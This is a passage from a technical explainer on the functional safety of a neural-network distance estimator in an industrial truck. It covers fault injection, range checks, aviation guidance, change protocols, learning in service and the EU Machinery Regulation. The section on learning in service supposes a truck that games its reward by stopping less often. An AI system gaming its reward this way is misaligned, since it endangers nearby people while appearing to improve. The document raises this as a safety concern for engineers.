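Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimates, followed by faults in the current and the temperature. The size of an input error was a poor predictor of its effect. Among the faults that forced a bit to 0, those in the temperature changed the data most but the estimates least. The network evidently relies less on temperature, which inspecting its weights would not have shown.

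When a bit stuck at 1, only the last two exponent bits had a large effect. A number between 0.5 and 1 has an exponent that ends in the bits 10. If the last bit sticks at 1, the number doubles, so 0.8 becomes 1.6. For a number between 0.25 and 0.5, the exponent ends in 01. If the second-to-last bit sticks at 1, the number quadruples, so 0.4 also becomes 1.6. (The paper gives the second pattern for all numbers below 0.5, but it holds only down to 0.25.)

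The effect of a fault therefore changes as the battery empties. When the second-to-last exponent bit of the voltage was stuck at 1, this fault affected the estimates only after the charge fell below about 44%. The fault was present from the start, but a test that ended at half charge would have missed it.

A conventional range check would catch both examples, since no scaled input should exceed 1. It would not catch a high exponent bit stuck at 0, which makes the number almost zero but leaves it within the range. A check for sudden jumps would also miss this fault if it is present from the first measurement, so the software would have to compare the sensor with another one. Skoglund and colleagues list range checks among the concerns of the AI component, but they also describe a conventional component that prepares inputs as falling under ISO 26262. A project has to decide which team is responsible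 for such a check, or each may assume that the other has written it.

The experiment does not show whether the estimator is safe. The team compared estimates with other estimates rather than with the true charge. Their main measure squares the errors, so it does not distinguish dangerous underestimates from overestimates. The training data cover only discharging, but the hazard arises during charging. The team also left to future work the testing of the monitor that is supposed to prevent overheating.

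### How aviation divides the work

Aviation guidance separates the trained model from its implementation more clearly. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding and covers systems that assist people or work together with them. The paper describes development as a W, or two Vs in a row. In the first V, developers specify, train and verify a model. In the second, they convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again as an "inference model".

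For the truck, the first V would end with a network that meets its limit of 0.050 m on the developers' computers. The second V would cover quantisation, compilation and the truck's processor, with their own limits. The tolerance that Valot and colleagues calculated for their helicopter network belongs in the second V. With the W, nobody can mistake a good result from the training framework for evidence about the aircraft.

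EUROCAE, which writes standards for European aviation, and the American organisation SAE International are jointly developing a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still a draft in 2025. Until such a standard is complete and authorities accept it, applicants have to agree with the authority case by case on how to show that a learned function is safe.

### What a change invalidates

Every certificate and test result applies to particular versions of the code and weights, and both change during a truck's life. Annex A of TR 5469 keeps the IEC 61508 techniques for modifications. Engineers analyse the impact of a change, verify the changed and affected modules, and revalidate the complete system if the impact requires it. The annex adds that developers should plan for foreseeable changes from the beginning. They should list the events that trigger a change, such as an anomaly in service,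 and write a protocol for changing the model.

The truck's protocol might look like this:

| Evidence | After a library update | After retraining | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the library | Repeat | Keep if the new weights stay within the tested range | Repeat |
| Checks of data and labels | Keep | Repeat for new data | Repeat for new data |
| Accuracy of the trained network in its original framework | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
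| Comparison of the truck's results with the reference | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Running time | Repeat | Repeat if the structure has changed | Repeat |
| Fault injection | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Staged encounters | Repeat a selection | Repeat all | Repeat all |
| Failure-free hours in service | Start again unless the results are demonstrably equivalent | Start again | Start again |

The condition in the first row is easy to forget. Suppose the library adds products in the 16-bit register from the earlier example, whose limit is 32,767. With two weights of 60 and two pixel values of 255, the sum is 30,600, which fits. After retraining, both weights are 70, and the sum of 35,700 wraps around to −29,836. The library is unchanged and its old test results still hold, but those tests did not cover how the new model uses it.

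If the developers want to change both parts, they should first test each change alone. Suppose a person stands 1.40 m away and the truck stops at estimates of 1.50 m or less:

| | Old weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Old library | 1.44 m | 1.47 m |
| New library | 1.46 m | 1.52 m |

With both the new library and the new weights, the estimate is 1.52 m, and the truck doesn't stop. The library alone adds 0.02 m and the weights alone add 0.03 m, so their separate effects would bring the estimate to only 1.49 m. The other 0.03 m arises only from the combination, perhaps because the new library rounds large weights more coarsely. Either change would have passed if tested alone.

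The same applies to undoing a change. If a technician restores the old weights because the new ones cause trouble, but leaves the new library in place, the truck may run an untested combination. The operator should store and restore approved combinations as a unit. TR 5469 also notes that developers need to know when it is safe to install an update and how to detect one that has failed. In a fleet of a hundred trucks, an interrupted update could leave three with new weights and the old library. Each truck can check both version numbers against a list of approved pairs at start-up and stay stationary if its pair is not listed.

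### Learning in service

A truck that learned while driving would change its model without any of these checks. TR 5469 allows such learning only at usage level D, where the AI cannot affect a safety function. Its introduction explains that the engineers' evidence loses its value as the behaviour moves away from what they tested.

Suppose a hundred trucks share one network and update it every night. If each truck runs 5,000 hours a year, the fleet collects about 1,370 hours with each version. If no failure occurs in that time, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of dangerous failures is below 0.0022 per hour, which is about 220 times the limit for SIL 1. If each truck learned separately, each version of its network would have only about 14 hours of evidence.

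The feedback a system learns from may also reward the wrong behaviour. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people. It may learn to follow the same people around and miss events elsewhere. A truck rewarded for avoiding needless stops could improve its score by stopping less often. It would rarely be corrected, because people are seldom in the way when it fails to stop. It might have to get into dangerous situations to learn reliably which ones are dangerous.

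Learning from frequent experiences can also erode what the network learned from rare ones. If a truck encounters 10,000 people walking and one crouching, each update mostly adjusts the network to people walking, and its estimates for crouching people may get worse without anyone noticing.

These objections do not apply to collecting images in service. The operator can send the images to the developers, who check the labels, retrain the network and release it as a modification with new tests. The fleet still improves with experience, though perhaps twice a year instead of every night. This is the right compromise for a protective stop. An adaptive network can still plan routes at level D, provided the stop works whatever route the network plans.

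### "Self-evolving behaviour" in the EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, will require an independent assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" from January 2027. It does not define self-evolving behaviour, so manufacturers have to decide whether the requirement applies to a network with frozen weights.

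The wording gives some support to the view that it does not. The regulation requires the risk assessment to include hazards that may arise later from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, and a frozen network has no such evolution. However, a training algorithm, not an engineer, produced the network's behaviour, so independent assessment is useful whether or not training continues. The list also includes "partially" self-evolving behaviour, which can be interpreted broadly.

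The main reason to plan for an assessment anyway is that a manufacturer who wrongly skips one may have to withdraw trucks from the market, which is much worse than losing time and money on an unnecessary assessment.

The regulation also applies to updates. A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes further protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so an operator who retrains the truck's network on local images could legally become its manufacturer. This is less likely if the original manufacturer has written a protocol for planned retraining, which is another reason to follow TR 5469's advice on foreseeable changes. These rules come from the 2023 text, so manufacturers should check for later amendments before relying on them.

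### What a certificate would have to cover

The certificates for NVIDIA's products described earlier apply to chips, operating systems and inference software. They provide useful evidence about the inference algorithm, but they do not cover the outputs of a trained network used to protect people. It is uncertain whether any certification body had certified a safety function at SIL 2 or above that relies on a trained network alone by late 2026.

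A certificate for the truck's complete stop function would have to name the hazardous event, the SIL, the operating domain and the exact versions of weights, software and hardware. It should also state what provides the protection. If a laser scanner stops the truck and the network only reduces needless stops, "AI-based safety function at SIL 2" may describe the product accurately, but the SIL 2 rating comes from the scanner. A buyer can check this by asking whether the certificate would still be valid with the network switched off.
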